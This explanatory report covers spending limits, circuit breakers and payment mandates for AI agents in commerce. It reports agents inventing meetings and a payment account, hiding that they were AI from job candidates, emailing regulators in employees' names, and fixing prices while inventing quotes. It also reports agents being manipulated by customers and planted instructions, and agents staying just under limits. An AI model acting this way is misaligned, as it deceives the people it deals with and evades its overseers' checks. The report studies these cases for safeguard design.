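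A spending limit also counts only the money that goes out. In *Agent Bazaar*, agents undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and a cap on purchases would not have prevented that. Knight lost money by selling as well as buying, which is why brokers limit the total value of positions in both directions. Knight's positions totaled $6.65 billion, but subtracting its short positions from its holdings would have given only about $350 million.

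### Proposals for markets full of agents

Limits on each agent may not be enough if thousands of agents react to one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto warn of a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading drove US share prices down within minutes. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where agents trade with each other, and call it permeable if trouble there can spread to the human economy. They think a large, permeable sandbox economy is developing by default. One way to make it less permeable would be to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money.

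Because people could not supervise such markets in real time, the paper proposes three levels of oversight. Automated overseers would enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity. An automated system would then put temporary holds on accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. At Knight, people were the only level of oversight.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, describes circuit breakers in more detail. A breaker could trip when transactions between agents rise suddenly, or when one group of agents takes an unusual share of resources. It would start with higher fees or rate limits for the agents concerned, and could go on to pause all non-essential activity. Small taxes on every interaction would discourage agents from flooding the market with requests. Agents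 could enter the market only with a cryptographic identifier tied to their owner's verified legal identity, and the same rule would apply to any agents they helped to create. The market could then apply one limit to all of an owner's copies, provided that the owner could not register under several names.

The paper also predicts that capable agents will learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spacing out their transactions. It therefore recommends changing the triggers and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do with their checks. However, an honest business's agent might then stop halfway through an order for reasons that nobody could have planned for. The paper acknowledges that many of its measures still need practical development.

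### What simulations have found

In 2026 Wang and Saxena tested several limits in a simulated stock market. They first asked three language models what to do with 300 shares in various situations, some of which included an unsourced headline saying the company was under investigation. When shown the headline, one model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, nearly always the whole holding. The researchers then simulated agents that made each choice as often as the models had, with each agent deciding once every four minutes.

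With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a crash in every run, with an average fall of about 9.6%. The simulated Limit Up-Limit Down pause never started in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the orders arrived over four minutes and the average price that set the permitted band fell along with the market price. A simple rule outside the model reduced the average drop to 1.1% by freezing the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall.

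The effect of a loss limit also depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. Wang and Saxena first stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position, which prevented the agents from deepening a crash that had started elsewhere. When they instead made the agents sell at the same threshold, 400 of 450 shocks grew into price falls of more than 50%, because each round of sales pushed more agents past the threshold. They recommend that a loss limit stop an agent from trading without selling its holdings.

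The freeze interrupted ordinary trading between 0.6 and 2.4 times per calm hour for the two models that traded without a headline. The risk of a crash also depended on timing. When each agent had a different decision cycle, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. Real agents are unlikely to run on the same schedule, so 13% may be the more realistic figure for 400 agents.

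*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested the effects of strict rules on trading agents. A circuit breaker froze any agent whose deals had too high an estimated chance of being harmful. The best threshold was 0.35. A stricter threshold of 0.20 cut the agents' combined payoff by nearly two thirds, and accepted deals became slightly more harmful. Raising a transaction tax from zero to 30% nearly halved the payoff and didn't reduce harm either. This is a reason to be cautious about taxing every interaction, although most of the agents followed fixed scripts and couldn't improve their behaviour in response to a tax.

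Their main result is that strict governance lowered welfare by 40% with no gain in safety. But the strict scenario also added an opportunistic agent and an adversarial one, and used different payoffs, so the result can't be attributed to the rules alone. In addition, "threshold dancers", agents scripted to operate just under the limits, produced more harm than the baseline. This shows what the behaviour predicted in *Distributional AGI Safety* could do, but not that agents would learn it.

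### Can a halt speed up the selling?

An investor who expects trading to stop has a reason to sell before it does. If enough investors do this, their selling pushes prices towards the level that triggers the circuit breaker, which economists call the magnet effect. The usual example is the circuit breaker China used in January 2016. It paused the whole market for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the main share index and closed it for the day after a 7% move. According to MIT Sloan, it went off on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it.

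*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which volatility rises sharply near the threshold for a halt, making a halt more likely, and finds supporting evidence in market data. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concludes that the January halts failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment.

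Other researchers disagree about the magnet effect. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no such effect in intraday data between China's 5% and 7% thresholds. For China's price limits on single stocks, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that traders became calmer as the limit approached. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) had already reported no consensus. Two bad days in 2016 can't settle the question, because nobody knows how far the market would have fallen without the breaker.

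China's failure may also reflect poor design. The thresholds for the pause and the closure were only two percentage points apart, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as the pause ended. Chen called the Chinese breaker "clearly not a successful experiment" but asked whether a different policy could have worked. According to an earlier abstract of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), breakers can raise or lower welfare, depending on whether investors are mainly sharing risk or speculating irrationally.

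The objection that traders will rush to sell before a halt applies mainly to halts that trap everyone in a falling market, and much less to limits on one firm or agent. If an automatic control had stopped Knight after $2 million, no other trader would have had a reason to rush. Whether AI agents would rush to sell before a market-wide halt is an open question. Wang and Saxena's simulation can't answer it because the models' instructions didn't mention that trading might stop. Keeping the triggers secret would make it harder to sell just before a halt, but agents might then treat every fall as a sign that one is coming.

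Agents could also agree in advance not to withdraw suddenly. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with fifteen AI depositors. The bank could survive if they kept their money in it, but it failed in 77% of runs. When depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate fell to 26%. The coalitions worked when most depositors joined early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

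## Project Vend: what happened when an agent was given a shop and a budget

Knight Capital lost money because of faulty code, but an agent built on a language model can also lose money because a customer talks it into a bad deal. In early 2025, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The customers were Anthropic employees, who started trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could chat with it.

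### Tungsten cubes and staff discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout, and use an email tool to order goods and ask for physical help. Andon Labs, an AI safety company that ran the experiment with Anthropic, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without disclosing this to Claudius.

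Claudius was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published prompt has a placeholder for the starting balance. Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell online for $15, it promised only to keep the request in mind.

The biggest drop in the shop's value came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Others wanted metal cubes too, so Claudius bought a lot of them and offered them for less than it had paid. A spending cap would have limited the loss by limiting how many cubes it could buy. Preventing sales below cost would take a price floor, a rule in the checkout software that rejects any price lower than what the shop paid.

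Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and giving some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced that it would end the codes, but brought them back within days. A weekly limit on the total value of discounts would have worked, but an identity check would not have helped, because the customers really did work at Anthropic.

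For a while, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An identity check that covered the shop as well as its customers would have helped, because the payment app could have refused any transfer to an account it had not verified as the shop's.

At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It said it had gone in person to sign a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. Such inventions are a problem for anyone using an agent's log to establish what it knew or agreed to. The log is better evidence if other software records the messages and payments as they happen and the agent can't edit it.

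### A manager built on the same model

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists the new tools, which included a customer database, a web browser, and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything. It still could not pay suppliers itself and had to ask a person to make each purchase, which is stricter than any spending cap.

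Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery time before quoting either. A separate agent that designed T-shirts and other branded goods also did well.

A new manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, was less successful. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price of an item, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic says the shop may have begun making money despite Seymour's management.

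The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Having one such agent approve the other's decisions provides little protection, because whatever persuades the shopkeeper is likely to persuade the manager too. Seymour, the manager, had told Claudius, the shopkeeper, not to accept a profit margin below 50%. If the checkout had enforced that rule, nobody could have got around it by persuading either agent.

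### Onions, a security guard and a false chief executive

An Anthropic engineer asked the shop for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere. If the price had risen by then, the shop would pay him the difference, and if it had fallen, he would pay the shop. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

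A spending cap would probably have missed this contract because no money changes hands at signing, even though the shop would owe $260 in January if onions doubled in price. An identity check would probably have missed it too, because there was no doubt about who the engineer was. A legal check would have caught it only if the person who wrote the check had thought to cover onions. It might be more practical to let the agent sell goods for immediate payment and require it to refer any other kind of contract to a person.

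On another occasion, an employee reported seeing people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A spending cap would have made this worse, if anything, since a lower wage fits more easily under the cap. A legal check could have compared the offer with the minimum wage. A simpler control would be to give the agent no power to hire. Claudius in fact had no such power, but a colleague had to point this out.

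The third episode began with a vote on the manager's name. One employee said their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius believed this without evidence. After the employee proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

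Claudius needed a reliable record of who could appoint a chief executive, one that neither it nor its customers could change. Checking Mihir's identity would have confirmed who he was, but not who had the authority to make that appointment.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop in their newsroom. One of them showed Claudius a PDF that appeared to prove the shop was a Delaware public-benefit corporation, along with fake notes of a board meeting. The board had supposedly suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Delaware's company register could have shown whether the corporation existed, and a digital signature could have shown whether a real director had approved the notes.

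Futurism reports that the newsroom shop started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A $100 limit per purchase would have blocked the PlayStation order but probably not the order for the fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock.

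### Shops that hire people

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna found contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed candidates for the shop, Andon Market.

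The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years, nearly three times what was in Luna's account. A card limit doesn't restrict what the business promises to pay later. The landlord is safer because Andon Labs, not Luna, signed the lease, as PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes.

Fortune (2026) reports that Luna chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna did not tell some candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

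One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but was no longer applying it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and decide whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. By mid-August the shop had not made a profit.

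Mona, the Google Gemini agent at a café in Stockholm, went further in dealing with outsiders. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and got permits for outdoor seating, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. In its first two weeks it also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The city would have caught this with an identity check that required a login or signature only the employees could use.

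Mona was bad at ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of it ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited memory, which made it lose track of earlier orders. Each order was cheap enough to pass an ordinary cap per purchase, so a monthly limit on each type of supply would have been more useful.

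*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that in June a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left of an initial 300,000 (about $28,000). Landymore, citing the Associated Press, puts the initial budget at $21,000. Either way, a fixed budget caps an agent's losses but doesn't stop it from losing nearly all of the money. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in.

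### Agents on both sides of the deal

In all these shops, the agent dealt mainly with people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent would search for restaurants, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay.

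The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

The value was twice the average price of what the customer wanted. Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the food cost $20 on average, an agent that paid $18 at a suitable restaurant scored $40 − $18 = $22. If the restaurant lacked the live music the customer wanted, the agent scored −$18.

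With an ordinary text search, the leading companies' models did better than simply buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the researchers gave agents the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

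Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. The paper puts the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although GPT-4.1 in one market chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third. Sellers in such a market would gain more from a faster server than from a better price. Identity checks and spending caps would not prevent this, since each purchase is valid on its own. The marketplace might do better by holding offers for a few seconds and delivering them together.

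Some simulated businesses lied in their descriptions by claiming a place in the Michelin guide, inventing reviews, or warning of food poisoning at rivals. Others included text that looked like instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the businesses that planted instructions often received every payment. An identity system could expose a false Michelin listing if the guide signed its listings and agents checked the signatures, but it would not stop a properly identified restaurant from planting instructions.

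Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for real belongings that the company ran among its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got a man the same model of snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

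Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods, to compare models. In two of the four versions, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got an average of $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

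People with the weaker model generally didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, so users couldn't easily make up for a weaker model. A spending limit wouldn't help either, because an agent can overpay on every purchase and stay within its budget. This kind of loss is hard to remedy through refunds or lawsuits because they depend on somebody complaining.

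### Where trust was never in doubt

The buyers and sellers in Project Deal were colleagues who had volunteered and would see each other again, and Anthropic had supplied the money. The trial could not measure how often a seller would take payment and disappear, or whether the buyer could recover the money from another country. Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial, and that the policy and legal frameworks for such agents don't yet exist.

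Small trials also miss rare events. If one deal in 10,000 ended in serious fraud, 186 deals would probably include none, but a service handling a million purchases a day would have about a hundred a day. The vending machines also did little business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, or roughly $28 per user. That is enough to attract pranks, but a professional fraudster would be unlikely to spend weeks on it. Customers may also come mainly to see the AI. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls Andon Market "part store and part social experiment".

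None of these shops tested what happens when the business can't pay. Andon Labs backed the leases and wages, so no landlord or worker had to rely on an agent's promise alone.

### Stronger models and price-fixing

Simulations can test harsher conditions, and they use newer models. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that suppliers may be hostile, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 5 turned $500 into an average of $11,182, according to TechFeed. Current models are much better at this than the one that lost money on tungsten cubes, although Andon Labs' real shops have yet to make a profit.

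In another version, the Arena, several models run competing machines and can email one another. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. The agents knew their rivals were AIs but wrote under human pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

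Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. In the onion case, the agents dropped the deal once someone told them about the law. Knowing the law was not enough to deter Opus 5, so a legal check has to be able to block a message or a price.

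Newer models do not always behave better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models but also earned less. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, reports that its successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The benchmark's instructions have told models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, so a model with more careful instructions might behave differently. But a business owner could well give an agent a similar goal, and would have a reason to prefer the model that earned more.

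Lasting identities would help a regulator trace a cartel to the businesses behind it, but they might also prolong price-fixing. Customers benefited when an agent broke a truce by cutting its price, and agents might do this less often if rivals could recognise them in later deals and punish them.

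## Payment mandates: how an agent proves it may spend

Anthropic could control Claudius's spending by giving it no way to pay suppliers, but a consumer's shopping agent has to pay sellers who know nothing about it. An ordinary card payment doesn't show the seller or the bank whether the user wanted the purchase. Payment mandates are meant to prove that the user wanted it.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a detailed specification for mandates, in September 2025. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI have their own systems for proving that an agent may spend.

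### What the user signs

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* classes every AI model as a potential attacker, because AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop an agent from being tricked by instructions hidden in the text it reads. All the checks must run in deterministic code. The screen where the user approves a purchase, called the trusted surface, cannot rely on a language model.

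Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the seller's payment processor, the card network and the credential provider (the firm that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet). Because of this split, the payment firms don't need to see what the user bought.

A mandate is "open" while it only sets limits, and "closed" once it refers to a specific purchase. Accounts of AP2's first version, such as *Agents of Commerce*, use the older terms "intent mandate" for the user's limits and "cart mandate" for the final order.

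### One purchase, step by step

The documentation includes sample data for an agent that buys a pair of gold sneakers for $199 while the user is away. The purchase works like this:

1. The user tells the agent what to buy, and the agent drafts two open mandates. In the sample, they allow one item from one seller for at most $200.
2. The trusted surface shows the draft to the user, who approves it with a fingerprint or similar check. This produces the signature. The mandates name a cryptographic key that only this agent holds, so nobody else can use them. In the sample they expire after an hour.
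3. The agent fills a cart. The seller signs the contents and price, which signals that it will fulfil the order.
4. The agent closes both mandates by signing them with its key. Each includes a hash of the signed cart, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the cart.
5. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
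6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the seller, who checks that the cart is the one it signed and that the items are on the user's list. The seller's processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and the user's bank approves or declines the payment.
7. The seller and the processor issue signed receipts.

A user who is present signs the actual cart, so the agent doesn't need an open mandate. If the seller can't tell whether a cart meets one of the limits, it can return an error and ask for the user's direct approval.

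### Gaps in the limits and the evidence

An open mandate normally covers a single purchase. A user can also allow repeat payments within a total budget, for instance once a month for a year, but someone then has to keep a running total of the payments.

The rule against using a single-purchase mandate twice depends heavily on the agent's own software. An agent that showed a $200 mandate to two sellers before either replied might buy two $180 items. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids this, and the fuller documentation says the control must be outside the language model. But the documentation only says that credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, and requiring them to do so would make users safer.

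The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, then gives an example of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The budget example is 1000.00, with no mention of cents. A company that misread a limit of 20,000 cents as $20,000 would allow payments a hundred times too large.

AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign on the user's behalf, without using the user's own credential. Sellers then have to trust that the company obtained the user's consent. If the user later denies having agreed, the main evidence will be a signature from a company with an interest in the outcome.

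After the purchase, the mandates and receipts together can show what the user approved, what the seller offered and what the bank paid. An investigator can recompute the hash to check that the payment belongs to that cart. However, AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records or how to decide a dispute. The bank's copy shows the seller and the amount, but the bank needs the checkout mandate from the seller or the agent to find out what the user bought.

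### The card networks and ChatGPT Wallet

In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced that agents in ChatGPT would be able to pay with Visa cards. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes tokens that each work for only one agent. The user sets a spending cap, chooses which merchants the agent may use, and decides the amount above which it must ask for approval. Global News adds that OpenAI must also approve the merchants, and that Visa planned human oversight during the trial stage. None of the limits Visa described covers how long a permission lasts.

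In the Mastercard demonstrations described earlier, the user confirmed the purchase, so the confirmed total served as the cap. Mastercard has also announced agents that buy services for businesses. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that wants an agent to start an advertising campaign. An owner who delegates a whole campaign has no single total to confirm, so they would need to set a budget and an end date.

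OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. It is available to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers who are at least 18 and have an eligible US card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This approval creates a record of what the agent was allowed to buy. The card network then issues a token. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and that neither the agent nor the seller sees the real card details.

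The wallet has no standing cap yet, because the user sees every total. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods. That would work much like an open mandate.

Some wallets already let users cap an agent's spending. Fortune (2026) reports that users of PayBox, from the payments company MoonPay, can limit an agent to purchases under $100 or ask to be notified before each purchase. Users have to put money into PayBox first, so an agent can't spend more than the balance. With a credit card, an agent could spend up to the card's credit limit, which may be thousands of dollars.

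None of these systems obliges a seller to deal with an agent, since a user's mandate only proves what the user allowed. Amazon and United Airlines both block agents from buying on their sites. In March 2026, a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. The agent had been logging in to Amazon accounts with their owners' permission. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the court did not consider the owners' permission enough, because Amazon had not given its own. The case went on to an appeals court.

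### A bad purchase within a $200 mandate

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy waterproof hiking boots for no more than $200. The agent drafts a mandate that lists three pairs from one shop. One of them, at $180, isn't waterproof. The user glances at the names and approves the list, and the agent buys the $180 pair.

The purchase passes every check because the price is below $200, the boots are on the list, the shop is the right one and the mandate hasn't expired. The user mentioned waterproofing to the agent, but AP2's standard limits cover only details such as item codes, quantities, sellers and amounts. The agent drafts the mandate, so its mistake becomes part of what the user signs. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user would see the boots and the total before paying, but might still miss the problem. If the only limits were a spending cap and an approved shop, the agent could buy a $180 tent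 instead.

The simplest remedy is to return the boots. AP2's sample cart allows returns within 30 days, but that is the seller's policy. US federal law gives shoppers no general right to return something they bought online. In the European Union, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right generally excludes flights and hotel bookings for particular dates.

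If the shop refuses, the user can ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the seller through the card network. The networks allow this for reasons that include fraud, goods that never arrive, and goods that are defective or don't match the seller's description. Here the user approved the payment, the boots arrived, and the shop never said they were waterproof. The shop can use the checkout mandate to defend itself. OpenAI says its wallet preserves card protections for "eligible disputes", but this dispute probably doesn't qualify.

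For debit cards, US law adds Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, which it defines as those that someone else starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. If a thief had bought the boots with a stolen debit card, the user would lose at most $50 as long as they told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. But this user gave the agent authority, so the bank doesn't have to refund anything. Regulation E also makes banks correct certain errors, such as transferring the wrong amount, but these errors don't include buying the wrong boots.

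The official commentary on Regulation E could be even worse for users. It makes someone who lends a card to a relative fully liable for any overspending until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission. If the same rule applied to agents, a user might have to pay for $250 boots despite the $200 cap. But the regulation refers to a "person", which an AI agent is not, and payment companies were supposed to enforce the cap. It is unclear how a court would decide.

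Regulation Z lets credit card holders dispute charges for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. For some purchases over $50, they can also take a complaint against the seller to the bank. Neither right helps here, because the seller delivered what the agent ordered.

The user could still make a claim against the company that provides the agent, perhaps for negligence. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that contracts between that company and its business partners don't bind the user. But few people would hire a lawyer over $180, so if the shop won't take the boots back, the user will normally bear the loss.

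AP2 doesn't say who should pay, but its records could help to distinguish this case from others:

| What went wrong | What the records would show | Who would probably pay under current rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose badly from the approved list | Every check passed | The user |
| The agent bought boots that were not on the list | The seller accepted an order outside the mandate | The seller |
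| The agent paid $250 | A payment company let through too large a payment | Unclear: that company, or the user |
| The boots arrived torn | The seller had agreed to supply that pair | The seller |
| A thief approved the purchase on a stolen phone | A valid signature, but not from the user | The bank or the seller, depending on the network's rules |

Liability for scams is harder to assign. Suppose a fraudulent shop hides instructions on its website that trick an agent into buying boots within its mandate. The user can seek a chargeback if the boots never arrive, but has a weaker case if the shop sends a cheap pair that matches its vague description. Regulation E generally doesn't protect people who are tricked into sending money themselves, and a bank could argue that the same applies when an agent with a valid mandate is tricked.

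### Authority to spend and authority to judge

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a larger loss of the same kind. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an airline's counteroffer that leaves out checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and each seller delivered what the agent ordered. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," writes Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also founded the company Integria AI.

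She wants mandates to record what the user cares about, including when the agent must stop and ask. AP2 could support some of this. Anyone can define a new kind of limit by specifying its format and how to check it, so a developer could add "nothing nonrefundable". A seller whose software didn't recognise the limit would have to treat it as failed, but could then ask the user to approve the booking directly. "Within a kilometre of the beach" would also work if sellers supplied reliable locations. But no seller's software can check whether a family would enjoy a hotel, which is the sort of judgment people want to delegate.

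In the boots case, existing rules leave the loss with the user but don't settle whether the user can recover it from the agent's provider. Wagman also argues that no rule currently decides who bears the loss when an agent stays within its budget but misunderstands its task, which is too strong for this case. She suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Here that might well be the provider, since one improvement to its agent could prevent the same mistake for thousands of users.

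Making the provider pay could also be affordable. If one $180 purchase in a hundred went wrong and the provider refunded it in full, the average cost would be $1.80 per purchase. OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout charged sellers 4%, which would be $7.20 on a $180 purchase. It would be harder to tell an agent's mistake from a user's change of mind. A user who regrets a purchase could claim to have asked for something else, and AP2's standard mandates record item codes and limits but not the conversation.

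Percentage fees would also give OpenAI a reason to favor expensive goods. It takes no cut of wallet purchases for now, but if it brought back the 4% fee, it would earn $7.20 when an agent chose $180 boots and $4.80 when the agent chose a $120 pair. Wagman wants an enforceable duty of loyalty for this reason, as Desai and Riedl do.

The payment companies reply that limits and better records will prevent most of these disputes or keep them small. Visa executive Jack Forestell told reporters that the company was changing its tokens and data collection to make sure such problems don't happen. AP2's documentation makes the narrower claim that the limits cap the damage even if an agent chooses badly. That is true, and it may be good enough for a user who can afford to lose $200, but the user in the boots example still loses $180 under a $200 limit. Better records would help a user whose agent had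 broken the limits, but here they would mostly help the shop prove that the sale was valid.

OpenAI can also point out that its users still approve every purchase. Wagman thinks this safeguard won't last, because an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button". But approval does give the user a chance to notice a mistake, such as the wrong weekend.

### The agent itself stays unregistered

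An AP2 mandate specifies the agent's key, but not which model the agent runs on, who operates it or how its earlier purchases turned out. AP2 doesn't require the agent to use the same key next time. According to the documentation, this is deliberate: the limits are supposed to work even if the agent is untrustworthy, and sellers who want to deal only with trusted agents have to identify them by other means.

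The card systems go a little further. Visa's tokens are tied to a particular agent, so a bank should be able to block one agent without cancelling the user's card. OpenAI asks sellers to recognise Web Bot Auth, which *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as a way of verifying signed requests from bots. Such a signature can show that a request comes from ChatGPT, but not who should pay if the purchase goes wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) criticises current agent protocols generally on the same grounds, because they can establish that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

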